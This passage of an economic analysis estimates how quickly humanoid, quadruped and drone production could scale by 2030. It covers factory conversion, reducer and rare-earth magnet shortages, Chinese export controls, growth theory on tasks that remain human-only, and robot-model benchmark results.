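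Artillery shells are the simplest product in the table, yet their output grew more slowly than fighter output did in the 1940s. American and European governments wanted more shells but did not turn their economies over to war production. A robot boom without government direction might look more like the increase in shell production.

To apply the range to humanoids, Denain and Rivière imagine a demand shock at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or a yearly multiplier of 2.5. The shock raises the multiplier to between 3.5 (2.5 × 1.4) and 5.5 (2.5 × 2.2). Three years of growth at those rates gives roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

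Much of this increase comes from the assumed trend. If production kept doubling every nine months without any shock, it would grow from 200,000 to 3.2 million in three years. With the drones' ratio of 1.2, it would reach just over 5 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether humanoid makers, who now sell mostly to laboratories and marketing departments, can reach 200,000 a year.

For quadrupeds, the same range of ratios shortens the doubling time from 10 months to between 5 and 8. That growth is faster than Binder's rates for a fully automated economy, even though people do the work. Robot making is a tiny industry that can draw steel, motors and workers from a much larger economy. It can outgrow that economy for several years, until it needs a large share of those inputs.

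### Building the factories

Past growth rates don't show which part of the process would hold robot makers back, so Denain and Rivière also estimated what an expansion would require, starting with factories. Besides constructing the building, a company must install and test precision equipment, develop the production process and train workers.

Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground on the factory. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with ample money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a similar project takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting a car plant, which takes six to 10 months. Ford, for example, needed eight to 10 months to convert its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

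Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory run by the humanoid maker Agility Robotics. It makes between 150 and 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. They assume it could realistically make 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 per square foot. Car factories produce about 0.1 cars per square foot. At 0.09 robots per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

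The estimate of operating staff may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of people per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing is above the range for car plants, but expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 would be a small share of the world's factory workers. The floor-space figure is also uncertain, because it is based on a production target at least 20 times RoboFab's current output.

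Tesla recently converted car production space in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid. The last Model S and Model X cars left the factory in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). On 21 October, Tesla announced that it had started making Optimus in the same space. The conversion took about five and a half months, slightly less than the shortest time Denain and Rivière expect. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla cleared the old line in 46 days. Chief executive Elon Musk said that most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was already at Fremont.

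Starting the production line is easier than keeping it supplied. Musk expects output to rise slowly at first. His target is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), but Tesla's October update gave no figure for actual production. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, Yi (2026) reports that Musk told investors Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the weakest link in the supply chain will determine output. Infobae reports that Tesla has called the robot the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed.

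A smaller company, Figure, says it raised production at its own plant from one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Even running around the clock, the plant would make fewer than 9,000 a year at that rate. The increase is therefore evidence about learning to run an assembly line, but it provides little evidence about parts supply at a much larger scale.

### The shortage of reducers

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number in one robot to see which parts would run out first. Most components are plentiful. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, for instance, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

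Reducers are the scarcest. These precision gear units sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for torque, so that a small, fast motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers go into joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million a year, and Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses 6, which gives

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

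Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Each robot needs 4, so the 2 million made each year would also limit production to 500,000 robots a year. Strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers, and the 12 million made each year would be enough for a million humanoids.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
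| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 each |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These limits assume that humanoid makers buy the entire world supply. Other industries need the same parts, so the real limits are lower, although public data are poor and Denain and Rivière think they may have undercounted production of some components. Expanding the supply of planetary reducers alone would not raise production, because cycloidal reducers would still limit it to 500,000 humanoids a year. To make even 2 million a year, suppliers would have to increase output of six kinds of component at once.

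However, 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025, so reducers did not limit that year's output. The binding constraint was probably the range of tasks robots could do, because most humanoids could do little useful work and few customers wanted them for it. A shortage of reducers would matter only after robots became much more capable.

Dexterous hands would bring that shortage closer. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a low- to mid-range robot with simple hands, whereas the current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or motorised joint units, in each hand. They estimate that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers in a robot, or more. Their basic humanoid has 22 reducers, 12 of them strain wave units. If the total rose to 66 and all the added ones were strain wave units, each robot would need 56 of those, and the current supply would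 be enough for only about 214,000 robots. The number could be lower still, because fingers need much smaller reducers than other joints and existing factories may be unable to make enough of them.

Robot makers could avoid some of this by using simpler hands, which need fewer reducers. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with plain grippers. But self-sustaining industrial growth also requires jobs such as wiring and machine repair, which robots with grippers may not be able to do.

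Reducer supply could grow quickly once buyers appeared. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times looser than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and do not need clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily, accepting low profit margins and working close to their suppliers and customers. Without a shock, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with current expansion plans. With a shock, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The larger estimate is a judgement about how suppliers would respond and goes far beyond their announced plans.

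Industry estimates also suggest that the supply chain is small but can grow. In *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, McKinsey puts actuators at 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts and expects suppliers to invest more as demand rises. According to The Robot Report, Figure claims that its suppliers can easily reach 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, within four years. Tesla's target for Fremont is ten times that, 1 million robots, in a single year. This is twice as many robots as all the planetary reducers in Denain and Rivière's count could support.

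### Production at the end of 2030

The table below gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of yearly production three years after a shock at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

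The humanoid figures are lower than the estimate of 10 to 30 million based on wartime growth because new factories and parts would take about a year to arrive, leaving only two years of fast growth. If humanoid production followed its old trend in 2028 and then grew at wartime rates, it would reach roughly 6 to 15 million, close to the estimate from factories and parts. Drone makers could respond sooner because they depend less on purpose-built factories.

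### A billion robots from car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd argues for a far higher figure, with converted car factories producing about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Like Shulman, he starts from the mass that the car industry handles. The world makes 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If factories could use half of that capacity, by weight, to make 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

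His figures imply that the capacity to build one car could build about nine robots. Denain and Rivière's figures imply about one, since they find that factories make similar numbers of humanoids and cars per square foot. At their ratio, all the world's car plants would make about 80 million robots a year. The roughly tenfold difference comes from one assumption, whether a factory's capacity depends on the weight of what it makes or on the number of machines it assembles.

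Weight is a poor measure of manufacturing effort if most of the work is making and fitting joints. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one reader noted that humanoids pack in parts more densely than cars and so need more machine time. Todd accepted that he should have allowed a factor of two for this, though he thought lighter parts might make robots easier to build in other ways. He added that converting only half the car plants would still give 500 million robots, so the order of magnitude would hardly change.

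Floor space is also an uncertain measure, because RoboFab has not come close to its target. Fremont may yet support Todd's ratio. Sales of the Model S and Model X never came close to a million a year, so if Tesla makes a million robots a year in their old space, it will be making several for every car it used to build there.

Parts are a bigger problem for Todd's estimate. A billion humanoids with 6 planetary reducers each would need 2,000 times the current supply of reducers. Even 80 million would need 160 times the supply, compared with the 10- to 30-fold increase that Denain and Rivière think possible by 2030. Todd says some other input might become the bottleneck. In the LessWrong discussion, he passes on a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

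Spare parts would add to the demand. Another reader in that discussion estimated that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and go through two engines and three transmissions. A robot working around the clock might wear out its joints in a similar way. Todd expected maintenance to matter less because he had assumed a working life of only three years. But the shorter the working life, the more of each year's production goes to replacing old robots.

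A reader of Todd's site objected more broadly that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because a large plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region. The reader compared humanoids to medical robots and chipmaking equipment, which workers still build largely by hand, and expected the move to mass production to take 20 years. That seems too pessimistic given the growth in quadrupeds, which already sell for as little as $1,600, but a humanoid with dexterous hands is much harder to make.

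The two estimates also cover different periods. Todd allows up to five years, while Denain and Rivière allow three. If production kept growing at wartime rates for two more years, their estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids would rise to about 60 to 300 million. Reducer output would have to keep pace, and Denain and Rivière do not claim it could.

In the LessWrong discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that if people converted factories as if humanoids were the key to winning a world war, production could grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He thought the wartime aircraft record showed slower growth, roughly tenfold over the first year or two and then about a doubling each year. Todd replied that five years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot, and that industry had not quite achieved it in the war.

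The wartime figures support Todd's doubt. If robot production grew 2.8-fold each year, as fighter plane production did, it would rise from 10,000 to about 1.7 million in five years. One year of tenfold growth followed by four doublings would bring it to 1.6 million. Both totals are about 600 times smaller than a billion. Reaching a billion robots in that time would therefore require either a very favourable conversion from cars to robots or a source of speed that wartime industry did not have.

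Kokotajlo's other scenario includes such a source, because superintelligent AI directs the whole effort and governments waive their rules. He guessed that the AI could plan the conversion of existing factories in a week and have them making a million robots a year six months later. Production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. He said SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, which he took as evidence that better management can speed up industry. Todd thought a further fivefold speed-up was plausible. Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out such help, so they cannot rule out a speed-up from it. But a comparison between two rocket companies is weak evidence that a whole supply chain could multiply its output by 100,000 in a year.

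Other estimates are much longer. Todd calculates that if production only doubled each year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* suggests 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. All these estimates start from a robot good enough to be worth making. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether current machines were that good or would need another decade of work. Another replied that software was the main obstacle, since engineers could probably already build a capable but expensive hand.

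### Export licences for rare-earth magnets

Governments can also cause parts shortages for robot makers by restricting exports. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025) reports Musk's statement that the restrictions had affected Optimus, whose arm actuators use such magnets. According to Fortune, these magnets allow a motor to fit into a small space without overheating or breaking. Fortune also cites a 2023 estimate that China makes 92% of the world's rare-earth magnets.

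Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that China's new export permits for magnets would probably delay shipments by weeks. The magnets existed and China had the capacity to make more, so the constraint was permission to export them, though the effect on Tesla was the same as a physical shortage. Officials could have ended the delay at once by issuing a licence. Better robots would not have helped, and building new magnet factories outside China would have taken much longer. Robot makers inside China could still buy magnets without an export licence.

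In October 2025, China announced wider controls that covered more elements and applied to foreign products with even trace Chinese content, according to Baskaran (2025) in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China paused these measures for a year after a summit with the United States and has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027. It does not make clear whether the pause covers the April licences. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, says the April licences remain in force, including those for the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets.

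China still shipped 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). If a humanoid needed five kilograms of magnets, an invented figure for illustration, the August shipments would supply about 100,000 humanoids, six times as many as the world made in 2025. So a small robot industry could probably get enough magnets by outbidding other buyers. The same licensing rule would be a much tighter limit on making a million robots a year, which would take 5,000 tonnes, or more than four-fifths of a year's shipments at the August rate.

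Rare-earth prices may already be rising. In the first ten months of 2026, China's exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds, excluding magnets, fell by 8.7% in weight but rose by 46.4% in value, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 60%, though part of this could reflect a shift towards more expensive elements.

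The licences did not stop Tesla from starting production at Fremont in October 2026, and the problems Musk described by then were mainly with the robot's hands, reliability and AI. But China could restrict other parts of the supply chain. *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July China threatened to retaliate against American limits on imported robots, and that it might use rare earths to do so.

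On 30 November, China announced export controls on some legged robots and on certain powerful integrated joints, which combine a motor, reducer, encoder and drive. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) says the controls cover advanced humanoids. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) says they exclude most two-legged robots and cover only joints designed for the controlled machines. The controls on technology are broader, since exporters will need licences from 29 December for designs of dexterous hands for any legged robot.

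Western humanoid makers would be vulnerable if China extended the rule on joints to humanoids. Teslarati reports that in September Tesla approved three Chinese companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as mass-production suppliers for Optimus. If China refused them licences, Tesla's Fremont line could run out of parts even though Chinese factories had plenty to sell.

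## How many tasks robots must cover before growth takes off

The production estimates for 2030 assume that robots can already do most manual jobs. But even if robots did most of the work in every mine and factory, people might still have to do the rest. Growth would then depend on how much work was left and how many people could do it. Economists developed a theory of this situation partly to explain why generations of automation have not made rich economies grow faster.

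### Weak links and cost disease

Two tasks are complements if doing more of one is of little use without more of the other. A building crew that pours concrete ten times as fast will not finish ten times as many buildings if its electricians work at their old pace. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily producers can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of the others. If σ is zero, producers need the tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. If σ is one or more, unlimited growth in some tasks is enough for unlimited output. If σ is below one, output has a ceiling while a group of tasks does not grow.

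In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below one. They give the example of computers, whose share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com boom to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. With a 3% share and a σ of 0.5, unlimited free computing would raise output by only about 3% if the supply of everything else stayed the same.

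Cost disease, described by the economist William Baumol, is the same process in terms of prices. As machines make some goods cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on things machines have not improved. Farming used to be most of the economy and is now a small part of it, as Shulman notes in the 80,000 Hours interview, because food became cheap. In a robot economy, steel might cost almost nothing, and wiring the substation might take up most of a new factory's budget.

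Physical tasks are likely weak links because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this idea to a growth model. In that model, a single essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate is enough to keep people in production permanently. However, the model can't show that such a task exists.

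### Why 95% differs from 100%

Charles Jones had earlier developed a task model of AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, restate it in a simple form. Production consists of many equally important tasks. Machines can do a share b of them, and only people can do the rest. With K units of machines and L workers, output is

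Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here K/b is the amount of machine work on each automated task, and L/(1 − b) is the human work on each of the others. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as K grows. The human term stays the same and puts a ceiling on output. With b at 95%, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. Investors would probably stop building machines well before output reached the ceiling, because an extra one would earn almost nothing.

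If machines can do every task, the number of workers no longer limits growth. Output becomes AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the productivity of a worker. Reinvestment then makes the number of machines grow exponentially. If engineers also raise A, growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek describe robots doubling in number one year and tripling the next. The Von Neumann growth rate applies to this fully automated case.

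Growth can take off without machines doing every job in the economy. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Mookherjee and Ray showing that capital can multiply rapidly if machines do all the work of making capital goods, even if making consumer goods still requires people. This supports Binder's view that childcare and legal work are irrelevant to how fast industry could grow.

The distinction between automating 95% and 100% of tasks is also less sharp if engineers keep automating the remaining tasks. According to Trammell and Korinek, output grows exponentially if a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, halving the share done by humans every year would double the ceiling on output every year.

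American history suggests that growth depends heavily on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as they did, the United States would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity. (This is the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.) The figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the pattern holds for robots, a better welding robot would add much less to growth than the first robot that can repair a furnace.

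### Binder's one-in-20 reply

Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate but thinks this would change little at first. He argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects that someone will probably have found a way to automate that task by then.

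The task model can test this reply. Assume that robots are unlimited, so that only the human term matters, and set today's output and workforce both at 1. Let f be the share of tasks that stay human. If all workers move into those tasks, each task gets 1/f units of labour, and output rises to

[f × (1/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If nobody moves, each human task keeps its original one unit of labour, and output rises to

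f^(1/ρ) = (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If 5% of tasks are human tasks, 1/f is 20. With fixed proportions, σ is zero and the exponents are 1 and 0, so the ceiling is 20 times current output if everyone moves, and output does not grow if nobody does. With σ at 0.5, the exponents are 2 and 1, so the ceiling is 400 times current output if everyone moves and 20 times if nobody does. The table is this report's own calculation from these formulas. Each cell shows the ceiling as a multiple of current output.

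| Elasticity (σ) | 5% human, all workers move | 5% human, none move | 30% human, all workers move | 30% human, none move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 72 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 20 | 11 | 3.3 |

So Binder's figure is correct for fixed proportions if all workers move to the remaining human tasks, and too low if producers can partly substitute one task for another. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, so if output doubled every year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the last 5% of tasks before growth stalled. If 30% of tasks stayed human, the fixed-proportions ceiling would be 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times current output, and growth would stop before output had doubled twice.

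In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used the same formula with 10% of tasks left to humans and an elasticity of 0.5, and found a hundredfold increase in output. They cite estimates of the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. They point out that published estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, and part of that replacement comes from firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Substitution should be harder when the set of automated tasks is fixed. This is a good argument for a lower figure, but even at 0.3, with 5% of tasks left to humans, the ceiling is 72 times current output if workers move to those tasks.

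The size of the human share is a more important uncertainty. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information about it and that nothing in their argument implies it should be below 25%. The share in the formula is a share of working time. Robots might be able to do 95% of the items on a list of factory tasks, but if the other 5% took up 30% of the hours, the lower ceilings would apply.

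Binder's reply may be too cautious in one respect, because the industries that build machines employ only part of the workforce. If they employed a fifth of all workers and everyone else could join them, the fixed-proportions ceiling for those industries would be 100 times their current output. But reaching it would require everyone in other jobs, including nurses and teachers, to leave them.

The highest ceilings also matter little in the first years of growth, because the number of robots will be limited. In the fixed-proportions case, a twentyfold increase in output requires 19 times as much machine labour as the present human workforce supplies. For the American labour force of 165 million, that is the work of about 3.1 billion people. With an elasticity of 0.5, reaching even half of the 400-fold ceiling would require machine labour equal to 361 times the present workforce.

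### Workers who cannot move

Much of the growth in Binder's reply depends on people changing jobs. If tasks come in fixed proportions and only a tenth of the freed workers move into the 5% of tasks that robots can't do, output can rise to 2.9 times its current level, compared with 20 times if they all move. Many workers would need months or years of retraining, and the new jobs might be at mines and building sites far from where they live.

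High pay would attract some people to the tasks robots don't do, but the same boom could give many others enough income from investments or public benefits to refuse physical work. Licensing rules and union agreements could also keep people out. Legal restrictions can therefore hold back growth both by reserving tasks for people and by limiting which people may do them.

A shortage of specialists is harder to solve, because adding workers who lack the needed skill does not help. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* represents this by giving each type of skill its own fixed supply. Suppose that specialists do only 0.1% of industrial work, that nobody else can do it, and that training can increase their number by 10% a year. If production requires fixed proportions of each type of work, output can grow by at most 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. The ceiling calculation for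 the same 0.1% human share would have allowed a thousandfold increase.

A single uncovered step can stop a whole supply chain in the same way. When the lining of a blast furnace wears out and nobody can replace it, the mill makes no iron, however many robots it has to roll steel. Fixed proportions probably describe such a failure well over weeks or months, but over years firms can import the missing product or change the process. Redesigning a task can also let robots do work that used to need people. Binder points out that industrial work demands dexterity because engineers designed it for people with hands, and that a tool could be built into a robot's arm so that the robot would not have to grip it.

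Economic models represent these adjustments crudely. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of automation, which uses one fixed number for how strongly human and AI labour complement each other. The paper says the real pattern is probably much more complex and changes over time. This version of the model also leaves out rules that reserve occupations for people.

People may keep doing some tasks mainly because those tasks produce little data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn tasks from data and can apply what they learn to related tasks. A few closely related tasks can then be automated quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere. The paper proves that growth in this model still eventually becomes explosive, even when tasks are strongly complementary, because data accumulates without wearing out. It also finds that when tasks are complementary enough,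 markets at first put too little capital into the tasks with the least data. For robots, that could mean too few trials of awkward maintenance jobs that every factory needs.

### Growing before robots are capable

AI-directed human labour could raise output while robots still lack important skills. Forethought estimates the possible gain by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
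|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More manual workers | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

Multiplying the factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The worker factor comes from differences between people doing similar jobs. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. For the organisation factor, Forethought notes that top firms are about three times as productive as the average. For the last factor, it assumes that many office workers take manual jobs after AI takes over their work.

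These differences are weak evidence of what AI direction could achieve, because none comes from a trial of it. A top firm may have better machines and staff as well as better managers. AI advice would not supply the machines, and the worker factor already includes the effect of better staff. If better organisation gave a gain of 1.5 times and extra workers another 1.5, the total would be 4.5 times.

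The estimate also leaves out equipment. Doubling the number of people in a factory will not double its output unless they have more machines or work extra shifts. In Binder's input-output calculations, running plants every hour of the week slightly more than doubles the growth rate when labour is free, which suggests that existing plants could produce roughly twice as much. A tenfold increase in output would therefore require many new factories.

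AI could still matter a great deal for the last tasks left to humans, because its directions would make it easier for people to move into that work. Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that chip companies struggle to expand because they lack trained staff, while the world has plenty of people who could do the manual work. An AI with an expert's knowledge could guide a new technician through each step. This would help most with tasks where the hard part is knowing what to do, and less with welding or fine assembly, where a beginner also needs practice.

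If direction from AI doubled what each person could do in the remaining 5% of tasks, the fixed-proportions ceiling would rise from 20 to 40 times current output. But multiplying Forethought's full tenfold gain by Binder's twentyfold gain would double-count people leaving other jobs for manual work.

### The sceptical economists

Many economists expect much smaller effects from AI. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Binder criticises a Nobel laureate's estimate, evidently Acemoglu's, for assuming that AI would stay about as capable as it was in 2023. Acemoglu's figure forecasts the effect of limited AI tools over ten years, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of robots that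 could do 95% of industrial work. It is relevant to timing because it would be roughly right if such robots took much longer than a decade to arrive.

Jones and Tonetti's forecast allows for rapid improvement, because in their simulation automation speeds up research and the new ideas make more automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

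Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than this. It reports that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, and predicts at least 30%. Both sides agree that weak links matter but disagree about how soon they will disappear, which the theory cannot settle. The simulation covers the whole economy, including services such as health care and education, so industrial output could grow faster than its totals.

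The policy analyst Samuel Hammond objects to the growth theory itself. In the models that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output depends on capital raised to a power β. If β is slightly below 1, each addition to capital yields less than the last, and growth from accumulation alone eventually fades. If β is above 1, output heads towards infinity. Hammond argues that a forecast should not depend on such small differences in β. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate with β as low as 0.68, because better technology would offset falling returns, but Hammond doubts that research would stay as productive once AI researchers were plentiful.

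That is a reasonable doubt about ever-accelerating growth, but a weaker objection to annual doubling, because Binder's calculation assumes no research and a β slightly below 1 slows growth only gradually. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, which suggests a β of about 0.95 under full automation. At that value, if machines did not wear out, the growth rate would fall by about 30% after the stock of machines had grown a thousandfold.

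Hammond also argues that success in one industry does not carry over to the rest of the economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers tire of pizza and start buying hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with hamburgers. He expects AI to speed up growth for a time but struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year.

Shulman replies that many of these objections assume AI will fail at some job people can do. He says several capable economists who at first ruled out explosive growth turned out to be making this assumption without noticing. Where something does remain scarce, he argues, it would usually start as a small part of the economy. If it grew from 1% of spending to 99% while everything else increased a thousandfold or more, people would still end up with perhaps a hundred times as much as before. Farming's share of the economy shrank in this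 way, and people today are far richer than when it dominated.

This answer is strong for the goods people buy, since consumers can do without more of a scarce service. It is less convincing for steps in production, because a steel mill cannot run without a furnace lining. Shulman accepts that a production step that takes a fixed amount of time, such as growing a crystal or letting metal cool, could limit growth in principle. But he says he has not found one that would stop it, and many slow processes can run in parallel. Slow human training is harder to run in parallel if only a few experts can teach a skill.

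## What controlled tests show robots can do

The results of the task models depend heavily on an assumed share of work that robots can do. Controlled tests measure part of that share, because the testers set the tasks and count the failures. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best robot models completed most of the simple tasks that people had taught them on the spot. They did much worse on new tasks in independent tests, and somewhat worse in a leading developer's own tests.

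### How robot models work

Many robotics companies now use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Google introduced the approach in July 2023 with RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google's researchers took a language model that could also interpret images and trained it to produce robot actions. In one trial, they told a robot to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The robot did so even though she appeared nowhere in the robot data, because the model had learned what she looked like from the internet.

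Training usually starts with teleoperation. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands. The network then learns to predict the commands from the rest. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, express the aim as

maximise the average of log π(a | o, C)

where o stands for the recent images and joint positions, C for the instruction and other context, and a for the next short series of commands. The model, π, gives a probability to each possible series, and training raises the probability of the commands in the recordings.

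A robot trained only to copy people has little experience of its own mistakes. If its gripper drifts a centimetre off course, it may reach a position that no operator recorded. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method to produce specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It then trained π0.7 on recordings of robots running these models, along with human demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people and material from the web.

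To keep the robot from learning bad habits from the failures, the company labels recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as poorer recordings were added, while models trained without them could get worse. This makes data cheaper to gather, since a company no longer has to throw away every clumsy attempt.

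π0.7 has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them belong to a part that interprets images and text. A smaller part generates movement by starting from random numbers and refining them, in five steps, into a plan of 50 commands. This method lets the model pick one of several good grasps, whereas the average of two good grasps might miss the object altogether. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so each plan covers one second. The robot carries out 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it and then switches to a new plan based on newer images.

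### Taught tasks and new tasks

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, late 2026) tested five robot models with and without teaching. For the taught tasks, the team recorded 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and trained every model on them. Each model then had 25 attempts at each task. Most tasks were household or office jobs, such as stacking bowls, closing a laptop, sweeping up tissues and taking a bowl out of a microwave. The table gives average success rates over five tasks per robot.

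| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (low-cost arm) | 82% | 78% | 59% | 40% | 37% |
| Franka (research arm) | 42% | 84% | 54% | 16% | 41% |
| Bimanual-YAM (two arms) | 20% | 94% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages don't show how unevenly the models performed across tasks. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in a pen holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in 22 times out of 25 but never opened the drawer. The high scores are also weak evidence of how the models would perform in new rooms, because the demonstrations came from the same robot in the same place as the test, although objects could start in different positions.

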